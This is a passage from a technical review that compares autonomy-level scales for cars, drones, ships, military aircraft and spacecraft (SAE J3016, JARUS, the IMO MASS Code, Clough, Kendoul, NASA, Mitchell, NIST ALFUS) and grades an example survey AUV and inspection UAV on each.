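The best-known levels of automation are those for cars, which SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) defines in its standard J3016. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) cites the April 2021 edition.

J3016 bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, the operational design domain (ODD) and fallback, not on how a computer presents options or reports its choices. The dynamic driving task is all the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to other road users, but not choosing a destination. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a function to work, such as motorways in daylight. When the system fails or leaves its ODD, a person or a machine must provide the fallback by taking over the driving or bringing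 the car to a safe stop.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond to a request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

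A Level 3 car depends on a person who is ready to take over when something goes wrong, while a Level 4 car does not. If nothing goes wrong, the two could drive identically for a year. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in the range of conditions in which the car can drive itself.

A higher level therefore does not always mean a more capable car. A shuttle that drives itself at walking pace along one street can be Level 4 if it can always bring itself to a safe stop, while a car that handles most motorways but needs a watchful driver is Level 2. Summaries often leave this out. For example, the simplified table in the National Academies report describes Level 4 as working under "nearly all conditions", and misprints its number as 5. The levels apply to the feature in use, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town.

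The same report warns that levels from other industries, including cars, do not transfer directly to ships because the operating environment is so different. Fallback, for example, differs between vehicles. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but a multicopter that stops its motors falls, a ship that stops its engines may drift onto rocks, and an AUV that drops ballast and floats up may surface in front of a ferry. Designers have to work out what counts as a safe state for each kind of vehicle, and sometimes for each place.

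### Drones: the JARUS levels

Aviation regulators from many countries cooperate on rules for drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), through the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). The group's *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) presents a grading method that combines levels of automation with an assessment of their effect on safety. It describes the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service provider and regulator at each level.

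JARUS recommends reserving the word "autonomy" for systems that can operate without any human intervention, which excludes many current drones. It therefore grades automation, as Newman recommended, and it grades each function separately. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, a summary of the method, gives the example of "follow-me" mode, in which a drone films a moving person. Sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles can each have a different level of automation, as can the mode as a whole.

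The summary also traces a single function, airspeed control, through all six levels.

| JARUS level | Division of work | Airspeed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The human does everything | The pilot sets the throttle with no airspeed reading |
| 1, assisted operation | The machine helps from outside the control loop, for example with information | The system shows the airspeed and its limits; the pilot adjusts the throttle |
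| 2, task reduction | The human leads and the machine does part of the work | The pilot commands an airspeed; the machine works the throttle |
| 3, supervised automation | The machine leads; the human monitors continuously and can step in | The machine chooses the airspeed under the pilot's supervision |
| 4, manage by exception | The machine works alone and calls the human when there is a problem | The machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches set limits |
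| 5, full automation | The machine has full responsibility and the human normally cannot intervene in flight | Nobody expects the pilot to monitor airspeed or intervene |

JARUS relates these levels to the control loop. A human in the loop provides the inputs and evaluates the results. A human on the loop monitors a machine that does both, and a human off the loop is not involved. Level 3 needs careful interface design, because the pilot must have enough information to move from on the loop to in the loop when something goes wrong. At Level 4 the crew may stop watching, but only after the machine has been shown to perform the whole function in a stated ODD. The summary's example is a "drone-in-a-box", a surveillance drone that operates from its own docking station.

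JARUS and SAE both number their levels from 0 to 5 and both use the ODD, but the same number means different things at the top of the two scales. JARUS Level 4 is more like SAE Level 3, because a person must still be available to deal with problems. At JARUS Level 5 the person has no role, but regulators may allow such an operation precisely because its ODD is very small, whereas SAE Level 5 means an unlimited ODD. A drone that flies one fixed route over fenced land with no possibility of intervention could reach JARUS Level 5, while a comparable car would be SAE Level 4.

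JARUS also has no level for a machine that proposes an action and waits for permission, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An assessor has to put such a function at JARUS Level 2, reasoning that the human still leads, or at Level 1, treating the proposal as only information.

### Ships: from four degrees to modes of operation

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began in 2018 to check which of its rules would work for ships with little or no crew. It calls them maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). For that review, known as the scoping exercise, it used four degrees of autonomy, as the National Academies report them:

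1. A ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it, though some operations may be automated.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
3. A remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

These degrees grade both whether a crew is aboard and who controls the ship. The step from degree 2 to 3 removes the crew but leaves the remote operator's work much the same. The step from 3 to 4 replaces the remote operator with a computer. A ship that steers itself while its crew repair the engines does not clearly fit any degree, since its crew suggest degree 1 and its steering suggests degree 4. The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships avoids this problem by using a grid, with the type of automation on one axis and the manning of the bridge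 on the other. IMO accepted that a ship could operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

IMO then moved away from the degrees. In June 2023 its safety committee agreed on working terms that included "modes of operation" and "operational envelope", according to the *MASS Position paper* (2023) from IACS, the association of companies that classify ships. These terms are central to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the committee adopted in May 2026. The Code's definitions chapter contains no numbered degrees, and the form that accompanies a ship's certificate has no space for one.

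The form instead uses a grid that lists the ship's functions for each phase of a voyage. For each function, it gives the possible modes, who or what carries it out, who or what supervises it, and where they are. A container ship's form could record that software steers in the open ocean, supervised by a remote operations centre, that a remote operator steers near a port, and that engineers on board run the engines for the whole voyage. On the old scale, that ship would move between degrees 2 and 4 during the voyage, while its engine room would resemble degree 1 throughout.

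The Code defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action, which are the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. A process is "autonomous" if its designers built and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A ship is a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform on board, so more automation alone is not enough.

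The Code also uses the ODD, but only for individual systems. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits. For example, if the ODD of a camera-based lookout system excludes fog, the system should detect that it is outside its ODD when fog arrives. If radar and a remote operator can keep the ship within its envelope, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance, such as holding position, and tell its crew and remote operators. If that fails too, the crew or operators activate a contingency plan. The Code thus treats fallback as a condition that the ship enters, whereas J3016 treats it as a task for cars and identifies who performs it.

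Under the Code, people keep the final responsibility in every mode. Each ship should have a human master who has the means to intervene but need not be on board, and the crew or remote operators should always be ready to take over autonomous functions. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of a late draft, Friedman (2026) finds it contradictory that the Code defines autonomous functions by the absence of human intervention and then requires human oversight of them. She therefore doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

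Her objection fully holds only if "without human intervention" means that nobody can intervene, as in the EU's drone regulation. The Code has no numbered levels, but the requirement still in effect sets an upper limit on autonomy, because it seems to exclude anything like JARUS Level 5, where the human normally cannot step in, or Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, where the computer ignores the human.

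The Code is not binding, so governments may choose whether to apply it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) gives the timetable for a binding version. A period for gathering experience comes first, and the committee is due to work on the framework for that period at its December 2026 session. Development of the mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

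Those dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious. It kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that this might have to be revisited. The group had also run out of time to draft a framework for the experience-gathering period. Earlier delays support the delegations' doubts. According to IACS, the plan in 2023 was to adopt the voluntary code in late 2024 and the mandatory one in the first half of 2026. The committee instead adopted the voluntary code at the session planned for the mandatory one.

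The Code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international safety convention, and their remote operations centres. It excludes warships, other government ships on non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft. It applies only to surface ships, so it does not cover AUVs. *MASS Code*, an article from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST, gives the Code's scope as ships of more than 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

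Many USVs are far below that size. For craft under 24 metres, British industry has a code of practice with six levels of control, which the National Academies also describe. Level 0 is for craft with operators aboard. The other five follow Sheridan and Verplank's order but merge several of their steps. A person does all the thinking for an "operated" craft. A "directed" craft suggests actions and waits for permission, a "delegated" craft announces its intention and gives the operator time to object, a "monitored" craft acts and reports, and an "autonomous" craft acts without notifying anyone. Under the code, functions on the same craft may have different levels.

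### The two example vehicles

The survey AUV and the inspection UAV each get several grades on the ten-level scale, because each performs several functions.

| Vehicle and function | Ten levels | JARUS |
|---|---|---|
| AUV: choosing the survey area | 1 | Not applicable |
| AUV: following the planned lines | No matching level | Not applicable |
| AUV: dropping or reordering lines | 7, 8 or 10 | Not applicable |
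| UAV: choosing what to photograph | 1 | 1 |
| UAV: changing the route | 5 | 2 |
| UAV: steering round an obstacle | 7 | 3 or 4 |
| UAV: setting motor speeds to stay level | 8 | 5 |

People choose the AUV's survey area before launch, which is level 1. The AUV then follows the planned lines, which fits only Endsley and Kaber's level 3, batch processing.

The replanning is harder to grade because its level depends on when the assessor looks. When the battery runs low, the AUV generates the options, chooses one and acts, so it is at level 7 or above. During the dive, nobody can hear from the vehicle or give it an order, which amounts to level 10. After recovery, it is at level 7 if it displays the changed plan on the ship's screen, or level 8 if the crew have to look for the change in the log.

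The UAV's levels are easier to determine because its operator has a live link. The operator uses live video to choose what to photograph, which is level 1 on the ten-level scale and Level 1, assisted operation, on the JARUS scale. The UAV proposes a new route and waits for approval, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale and roughly Level 2 on the JARUS scale. It avoids obstacles by itself while the operator watches the result on video, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale.

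The UAV's motor control gets the highest JARUS grade because it runs too fast for a pilot to interrupt usefully. On the ten-level scale, it is level 8 if the operator can call up the motor data on request. A cheap toy multicopter would get the same grade for its motor control, so a high grade for one function is weak evidence about the rest of the aircraft. The UAV's four grades on the ten-level scale average 5.25, which describes its route changes but not its other three functions.

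The four-stage profile gives more detail about the same functions.

| Vehicle and function | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUV: responding to a low battery | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| AUV: finding objects in the sonar data | Vehicle | People, after recovery | People | People, on a later mission |
| UAV: avoiding an obstacle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
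| UAV: changing the route | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle proposes, operator approves | Vehicle |
| UAV: assessing turbine damage | Vehicle | Operator | Operator | Operator asks for another photograph |

The profile shows a weakness in the AUV that its ten-level grades do not. The AUV manages its own energy from start to finish, but it cannot interpret the seabed it maps, so it could pass directly over a sunken aircraft and continue along its line. The UAV also relies on a person for interpretation, but that person can request a closer photograph while the UAV is still at the turbine.

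J3016's fallback criterion gives a different result again. J3016 does not cover AUVs, and the survey AUV would be hard to place on its scale. The AUV moves through the water without help, which resembles Level 3 or above. But Level 3 requires a person ready to take over, and nobody can reach the AUV. Level 4 requires the system to reach a safe state by itself, and the AUV can only handle a low battery. It has no fallback if its rudder jams. A vehicle can therefore be at level 10 on one scale and fail to meet the conditions for the upper levels of another.

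Some grades would change even if the vehicle's decision software stayed the same. If the UAV's procedures require the operator to watch the whole flight, its obstacle avoidance is at JARUS Level 3. If the operator may look away until an alarm sounds, it is at Level 4, provided the aircraft can detect its own problems and raise that alarm. If the AUV's owners fitted an acoustic modem that reported every dropped line to the ship, the AUV would still drop the same lines, but its replanning during the dive would go from level 10 to level 7.

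## Scales that grade what an aircraft can do by itself

A scale that grades human control is a poor guide for a vehicle's software developers, because the grade can change while the software stays the same. Clough's team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory faced this problem when it needed to measure its progress in developing software to take over a pilot's decisions.

### Why human involvement was not enough

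A scale from the same period shows the difficulty. The team behind the X-45, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft, graded autonomy mainly by the operator's role. The National Research Council lists its four levels:

- Manual operation: the operator directs every mission function, though the aircraft still flies itself.
- Management by consent: the system recommends actions and prompts the operator for decisions.
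- Management by exception: the system acts by itself when there is no time to ask, and the operator can override it.
- Fully autonomous: the system acts in the same way and only alerts the operator.

The aircraft does much the same things at the top two levels. The X-45 team also placed all the autonomous vehicles that existed at the time at the management by consent level, so a laboratory could have improved its software for years without changing its vehicle's grade.

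Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* reproduces part of the Air Force team's reasoning from 2002. The team was writing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions", so it looked for a measure in human performance research. It settled on the OODA loop, which the Air Force already used to describe what pilots do. An assessor can then check how much of the pilot's work the aircraft can do at each step of the loop.

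Grading what an aircraft can do by itself separates aircraft that a scale of human control would rate the same. Suppose one aircraft flies a stored route and another searches for mobile missile launchers with its group, and neither communicates with a person until it lands. During the flight, both are at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but on Clough's scale the first is at level 1 and the second is at level 8 or above.

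### The Autonomous Control Levels

Clough's scale has eleven levels. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) describes an early version that graded perception and situation awareness, analysis and decision making, and communication and cooperation. The final version has one column for each step of the OODA loop. The table below condenses the four columns into one.

| Level | Name | What the aircraft can do |
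|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Senses its own attitude and sends data and pictures to a pilot, who does the rest |
| 1 | Execute preplanned mission | Flies a stored mission or a stored abort plan |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Checks its own health in flight and follows stored or uploaded plans in response |
| 3 | Robust response to real-time faults/events | Works out how serious a fault is and compensates for most faults |
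| 4 | Fault/event adaptive vehicle | Replans its path on board when something happens and manages its own resources |
| 5 | Real-time multi-vehicle coordination | Detects other aircraft, avoids collisions and predicts its own failures |
| 6 | Real-time multi-vehicle cooperation | Plans paths jointly with its group to meet a goal |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Estimates where an enemy is going and plans its own tasks |
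| 8 | Battlespace cognizance | Infers what others intend and chooses targets of opportunity |
| 9 | Battlespace swarm cognizance | Plans tactics within a group that pursues a strategic goal |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Knows everything in the battlespace and needs little guidance |

The lower levels build on one another, as the example of a failing engine shows. A level 1 aircraft tests itself only before and after the flight, so it does not diagnose the fault in the air. A level 2 aircraft detects the problem with its sensors and carries out a plan that people prepared for that case. A level 3 aircraft works out how bad the damage is, adjusts its flight controls to compensate, and compares what it can still do with what the mission requires. Simply returning home is no longer enough at this level. A level 4 aircraft also adjusts its route to the damage, for example by flying lower if the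 engine cannot hold the planned altitude. A level 5 aircraft can predict the failure before it happens.

The upper half of the scale covers working in groups and understanding an enemy. Baker and Phillips assign levels 0 to 5 to single aircraft and 6 to 10 to groups, though the name of level 5 already refers to several vehicles. A level 5 aircraft follows its own plan while keeping clear of the others, whereas level 6 aircraft plan together.

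Situation awareness appears mainly in the observe column, under the heading "Perception/Situational awareness". Level 1, near the bottom, lists "Preloaded mission data" and the sensing needed for flight control and navigation. Level 5 includes "Local sensors to detect others", fused with data from elsewhere. At level 8 the aircraft must infer the "Intent of self and others (allied and foes)", and at level 10 it must be "Cognizant of all within battlespace", which no human pilot could be.

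Level 5 therefore requires mostly perception, while level 8 also requires comprehension and projection. The scale spreads these across columns, so one ability can raise two grades. For example, an aircraft that works out what an enemy is about to do meets part of the level 8 entry under observe and part of the one under orient, "Enemy tactics inferred".

The levels are hardest to tell apart in the act column. Levels 2 to 5 share the entry "Self accomplishment of tactical plan as externally assigned", and levels 4 and 5 add only a distance to keep from other aircraft. A level 9 group achieves its goal with "no supervisory assistance", but a level 10 aircraft "Requires little guidance to do job", which, read literally, could mean it needs more help than the level 9 group.

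Real aircraft rarely fit a single level. A reconnaissance drone might detect other aircraft at long range, which is level 6 under observe, but fly a stored route, which is level 1 under decide. The National Research Council describes the Air Force levels as separate for each step of the loop, so this drone has four grades. The chart has no rule for combining them. Taking the lowest makes sense for safety, because a drone that detects a helicopter but cannot change course is as dangerous as one that detects nothing. An average would hide the drone's weak planning ability, so reporting all four grades preserves the most information.

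### Kendoul: guidance, navigation, control and readiness

In 2013 the robotics researcher Farid Kendoul published the Autonomy and Technology Readiness Assessment framework (ATRA) for unmanned aircraft. It also has levels from 0 to 10, but its columns are guidance, navigation and control. Engineers already divide the work on an aircraft this way, so a team that writes navigation software can grade it without first deciding which parts handle observation and which handle orientation.

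Kendoul uses "navigation" more broadly than most engineers do, to cover situation awareness (perceiving and understanding the surroundings) as well as estimating position and speed. At the lowest levels the human operator does all the perceiving. From level 4 the aircraft detects obstacles, from level 6 it recognises and classifies objects, and from level 8 it infers intentions and anticipates events. Kendoul places reasoning under guidance, together with path planning and decision making. Reasoning becomes important at level 6, where the aircraft replans its mission as well as its path.

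Kendoul also defines autonomy as a system's own ability, without help from people or any other external system. A laboratory quadcopter that relies on cameras on the walls therefore scores low on navigation, even if it can perform aerobatics. An aircraft that depends on GPS also scores lower, which would not happen on a scale of human control.

The other half of ATRA is technology readiness, a measure of a technology's maturity from level 1 (lowest) to level 9 (highest). Kendoul applied both measures to an autonomous helicopter built by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

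Pairing autonomy level with readiness level helps a buyer compare a laboratory prototype that can classify objects with a drone that only follows waypoints but has done so for years. The prototype has the higher autonomy level and the lower readiness level. Each pair of levels still has to be tied to a specific function, because one aircraft can combine a proven path planner with an experimental mission planner. ATRA also has no method for deciding how much readiness to give up for an extra level of autonomy.

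### NASA's simpler scale

NASA was planning aircraft that would stay in the air for weeks. *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, by Young, Yetter and Guynn, shows two concepts, one for 14-day flights and one for 100-day flights. Possible missions included following a severe storm for four to ten days and relaying communications for more than 30 days. The NASA group responsible found the Air Force levels "too many and too nuanced" for such work. Much of levels 7 to 9 would be useless for an aircraft that measures the ozone layer, because it has no enemy whose tactics it must infer.

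The group adopted six levels and gave each a nominal "hands-on time", the share of a pilot's time that safe operation requires. The last column of the table applies these percentages to a 14-day (336-hour) flight.

| Level | Name | Main features | Hands-on time | Pilot hours in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote controlled | The pilot makes every decision | 100% | 336 |
| 1 | Simple automation | A basic autopilot reduces the pilot's work | 80% | 269 |
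| 2 | Remotely operated | The aircraft does the piloting; a human decides where it goes and what it does there | 50% | 168 |
| 3 | Highly automated or semi-autonomous | The aircraft makes routine decisions and adapts to failures | 20% | 67 |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The aircraft turns a high-level objective into tasks and carries them out | Under 5% | Under 17 |
| 5 | Collaborative operations | Several aircraft work as a group | At most 100% for the whole group | At most 336 for the whole group |

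Situation awareness first appears at level 3, where the system "understands its environment". Level 3 also includes continuing the mission after losing the radio link, which takes more ability than the usual response of flying home automatically. Level 4 requires extensive awareness of both the surroundings and the aircraft's own condition.

Hands-on time brings human involvement back into a scale of capability. NASA included it because these flights would last longer than any pilot could stay awake, and because it wanted one operator to handle several aircraft. If each aircraft needed 20% of an operator's time, one person could in theory look after five. But all five might need help at once, for instance if they were following the same storm, and an average percentage would not show that. The figure also excludes sensor operators, so an aircraft with very low hands-on time could still need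 a full-time crew for its instruments.

Level 5 does not extend level 4 either, because a group counts as level 5 if its members are at level 3 or above. A level 5 group can therefore consist entirely of level 3 aircraft, each less capable than a level 4 aircraft.

### A scheme for combat aircraft

The Mitchell Institute, a research body attached to the US Air Force Association, proposed another scheme for unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and bombers. In *Beyond Pixie Dust*, Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) wanted pilots to be able to tell engineers what they needed without learning to program. The accompanying briefing slides (Mitchell Institute, 2022) criticise two existing schemes because the Defense Department's groups of unmanned aircraft, which depend mainly on weight, do not cover autonomy, and NIST's ALFUS framework does not specifically address aircraft.

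The scheme divides a pilot's work into three categories. Core covers flying the aircraft (Aviate) and deciding where it should go (Navigate). Mission covers sensors, weapons, tactics and the situation awareness they depend on. Teaming covers work with other aircraft. Assessors grade an aircraft from 1 to 5 in each category, and its grades can differ between categories.

| Category | Low end | High end |
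|---|---|---|
| Core: Aviate | A pilot uses the stick and throttle; a computer translates the inputs into control movements | The aircraft manoeuvres anywhere within its performance limits |
| Core: Navigate | A person plans the route and loads it | The aircraft plots its route and adjusts it as conditions change |
| Mission | An operator searches for targets and aims the camera; the system handles focus | The aircraft finds, identifies and tracks targets |
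| Teaming | The aircraft keeps its place in formation and fires when told | The aircraft shares information, takes its own shots and may suggest manoeuvres to its leader |

Levels 1 to 3 are low, partial and full automation. Level 4 is semi-autonomous and level 5 autonomous. Penney and colleagues place the main boundary between levels 3 and 4, where most of the decision making passes from human to machine, and illustrate it with an interception. The unmanned aircraft approaches an enemy from the front, offset to one side, and is due to turn in behind it. If the enemy turns towards it early, a level 3 aircraft flies straight on because the geometry no longer matches its stored turn, which gives the enemy the advantage. A level 4 aircraft detects the change and starts its turn early, climbs or dives to gain room, or chooses another tactic.

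On this scale, a level 3 system works only in a narrow set of conditions, always gives the same output for the same input, and does its tasks in the order a person chose. A level 4 system works in a wider range of conditions, may respond differently to the same input, and works out the order itself.

The criterion about inputs and outputs is the least convincing. An engineer could make a bad autopilot unpredictable by adding random numbers, and a deterministic planner could still solve the interception. Penney and colleagues partly concede this when they compare a complex deterministic system to a bouncing football, whose path is predictable in principle but not in practice. But the criterion then depends on how well an observer can predict the aircraft, which varies between observers. The range of conditions is a better test because engineers can measure it.

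Level 5, the top grade in this scheme, differs from level 4 in how the aircraft handles unexpected events, such as an engine failure or an unidentified threat. A level 4 aircraft uses a checklist or asks for help, while a level 5 aircraft diagnoses the problem and works out a response. The aircraft can still qualify for level 5 if it sends that response to the human flight leader for approval, an arrangement that ranks only 5 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

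Grades transfer poorly between capability scales, as formation flying shows. In December 2025 two prototypes of the Kızılelma, an unmanned fighter made by the Turkish company Baykar, flew in close formation without human intervention. On Clough's chart, formation flying outside a threat area is an example of what a level 6 aircraft might do. In the Mitchell scheme, by Penney and colleagues, keeping a place in formation is at the low end of Teaming. The grades differ because Clough compares formation flying with the flying of aircraft that must stay miles apart, and Penney and colleagues compare it with what an experienced wingman can do.

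### Awareness first, authority later

More recent scales tend to have six levels, following the car industry's model. Baker and Phillips compared scales from several industries before proposing one for spacecraft. They found that a common set of aircraft levels rises with the system's situation awareness. The system first senses, then understands the situation, then identifies risks and suggests responses, and at level 5 can act independently. Drone scales are very similar.

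Their spacecraft levels follow the same pattern. At level 0 the spacecraft can only put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 1 it keeps the ground informed of its situation, and at level 2 it forecasts risks and devises responses but has little authority to act. At level 3 it carries out its own plans for handling faults but must submit its mission plans to the ground for approval. At level 4 it carries out mission plans and reports afterwards, and at level 5 it reports on request.

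The levels up to 2 increase what the spacecraft can understand, and the higher levels mostly increase what it is allowed to do. Levels 4 and 5 differ largely in reporting, as do Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 and 8. Baker and Phillips also point out that the scales they reviewed do not explicitly include the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its task, and they leave this for later work. The same level could therefore describe both a satellite in an empty orbit and one manoeuvring among debris.

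### The inspection UAV, column by column

If the inspection UAV has an ordinary low-battery failsafe as well as obstacle avoidance, an assessor using Clough's chart could give it either the highest level at which it matches any entry or the highest level it reaches without missing an entry at a lower level.

| Column | Highest matching entry | Highest level without gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 5: local sensors detect what is nearby | 2: sensors monitor its own condition |
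| Orient | 2: detects that it has a problem | 2: the same |
| Decide | 5: avoids collisions | 2: follows stored or uploaded plans |
| Act | 5: carries out an assigned plan by itself | 3: the same entry, without the spacing rule of levels 4 and 5 |

The same aircraft averages 4.25 on one reading and 2.25 on the other. Its lowest grade is 2 on both, because it can detect a low battery but cannot work out how serious a fault is or compensate for it. The readings differ mostly because Clough's chart places fault handling below collision avoidance, whereas cheap drones acquired collision avoidance first.

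On the other scales, the grades are approximately these:

| Scale | Part | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendoul | Navigation | 4 | Detects obstacles, though it probably relies on GPS |
| Kendoul | Guidance | 4 | Plans a path round obstacles; people plan the mission |
| Kendoul | Control | At least 1 | Flies automatically; higher grades depend on how it handles faults |
| NASA | Whole aircraft | 2 or 3 | The operator decides where it goes, but it may need little attention |
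| Mitchell | Aviate | 3 | Flies itself in normal conditions |
| Mitchell | Navigate | 3 or 4 | Depends on how it finds its way round obstacles |
| Mitchell | Mission | 1 | The operator chooses what to photograph |
| Mitchell | Teaming | None | It works alone, and the scale has no zero |

NASA's description of level 2 fits the UAV well, because a human decides where it goes and what it does there. But if the pilot's attention is essential for only five of the flight's 25 minutes, the hands-on time is 20%, which is the figure for level 3. Choosing the photographs would not count towards that time, even if the pilot does it, because it is a sensor operator's work.

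### Where the wording runs out

The Navigate grade depends on how the UAV chooses its path, which the operator cannot see, just as the operator cannot see how the replanning AUV chooses its lines. If the UAV always sidesteps to the left when an object comes within five metres, it is at level 3. If it builds a map and searches for a clear path, it may be at level 4. The operator would see the difference only if the fixed rule failed, for example because there was a second obstacle on the left.

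Clough's scale also gives no success rate or conditions for "collision avoidance". A UAV might always avoid a stopped turbine blade but fail to avoid a turning one, whose tip can move at more than 200 km/h. Compensating for "most failures" could mean surviving the most common faults or surviving most kinds of fault, however rare. Engineers have to test the aircraft to settle such questions, and an assessor who has only the manufacturer's brochure can do little more than repeat its claims.

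Young (2007) proposed a "UAV Turing test" that could supply some of the missing evidence. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. An autonomous system and a human operator fly the same simulated missions, and assessors compare their average success. Reviewers also rate the intelligence guiding the aircraft in each task. If the human completed 48 of 50 simulated turbine inspections and the software completed 30, the software would not be ready to replace the pilot, whatever level its features suggested.

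The test suits Clough's original purpose because it compares the software directly with the pilot whose decisions it takes over. It works less well for abilities that no pilot has, such as correcting motor speeds hundreds of times a second. Its results hold only for the simulated conditions, so a UAV that matches a human pilot in light winds still needs a separate test in gusts.

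## ALFUS: grading mission, environment and human independence together

NIST's Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework scores a vehicle on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from people.

### From "autonomy level" to "contextual autonomous capability"

The group first met in July 2003, when people from more than 20 US government organisations came to NIST to talk about their unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and underwater vehicles. Clough and staff from the Army, the Navy, NASA and the Department of Energy contributed. In 2004 the group began working with Future Combat Systems, an Army programme that had the Defense Department's largest family of robots at the time. The group had held 17 workshops by the time Huang, Messina and Albus set out its metrics in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)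 Framework Volume II* (2007).

The group defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to reach its assigned goals by combining seven functions: sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting. The definition does not depend on human interaction, so a vehicle that plans well is autonomous in this sense even while an operator watches it. Members were still discussing whether to add learning and the ability to model the surroundings.

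At its first workshop, the group used "level of autonomy" for all three axes together. Most people used the phrase only for how much a person is involved, and the group eventually adopted that convention, keeping the phrase for the human independence axis and calling the full description "contextual autonomous capability". The new term covers the missions a system can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how much human independence it can be allowed while performing them.

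In ALFUS, a level of autonomy grades only human independence, and the mission and environment scores give the context for interpreting it. Without them, a washing machine would score as high as a robot scout, because neither needs a person while it runs.

The group also renamed the axes. The human axis was originally "human-robot interaction", on which a high score would have meant a dependent vehicle. It became "human independence", on which a high score means more autonomy, as on the other two axes. "Environmental difficulty" became "environmental complexity" because members found "difficulty" too subjective. Variants of the old names still appear in later papers. *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) expands HI as "human interaction", and *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) calls the axis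 "human interface", so readers have to check whether a high score means more or less independence.

### Human independence

The most direct metric on this axis is the ratio of human intervention time to mission time. If the inspection UAV's operator spends five minutes of a 25-minute flight on new routes and ten choosing photographs, the ratio is 15/25, or 60%. ALFUS counts all the time operators spend interacting with the system, whereas NASA's hands-on time leaves out sensor operators' work. The survey AUV's ratio is zero during its eight-hour dive.

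A summary table by Huang and colleagues links these percentages to levels.

| Level of human independence | Interaction time | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Approaching zero | Almost nothing; the system negotiates with the right people by itself |
| 7–9 | 6–35% | Provides strategic goals; the system keeps people informed |
| 4–6 | 36–65% | Provides tactical goals and approves decisions |
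| 1–3 | 66–95% | Decides and provides waypoints |
| 0 | – | Operates the system by remote control |

At 60%, the UAV is somewhere in levels 4 to 6, which also fits the way its operator approves new routes.

Another metric is the ratio of human planning time to mission time. The group describes it as the portion of the mission plan that people generate in advance, but that portion can differ widely from the ratio of times. If someone spends two hours drawing the lines for the AUV's eight-hour survey, the ratio is 25%, but people have produced nearly all of the plan because the software can only drop or reorder their lines.

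The group also grades the level at which a person gives commands. From low to high, the person can command:

1. a servo
2. the autopilot
3. a route
4. mission tasks
5. tactical goals
6. strategic goals
7. the whole mission

The survey AUV's crew load its route, which is only the third step of seven, but measured by intervention time the AUV is at the top of the human-independence axis. Its score therefore depends on how much weight an assessor gives the dive relative to the preparation.

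Another metric grades how well the system communicates with people. At the lowest levels, people decide what to communicate. Higher up, the system offers alternatives, prioritizes its messages or asks for approval, much as in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At the top, it works out whom to contact and negotiates with them. The group considered using Sheridan's levels as a metric but wanted to study them further.

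Operator workload is the hardest of these metrics to measure. The group suggested a scale of low, medium and high, then asked whether to define those levels by the number of screens an operator handles, the number of mouse clicks a task takes, or the share of time the operator can look away. In the slides *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang adds the operator's skill and the ratio of operators to vehicles.

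### Mission complexity

The group sorted its mission metrics under four headings: tasking, collaboration, planning and situation awareness.

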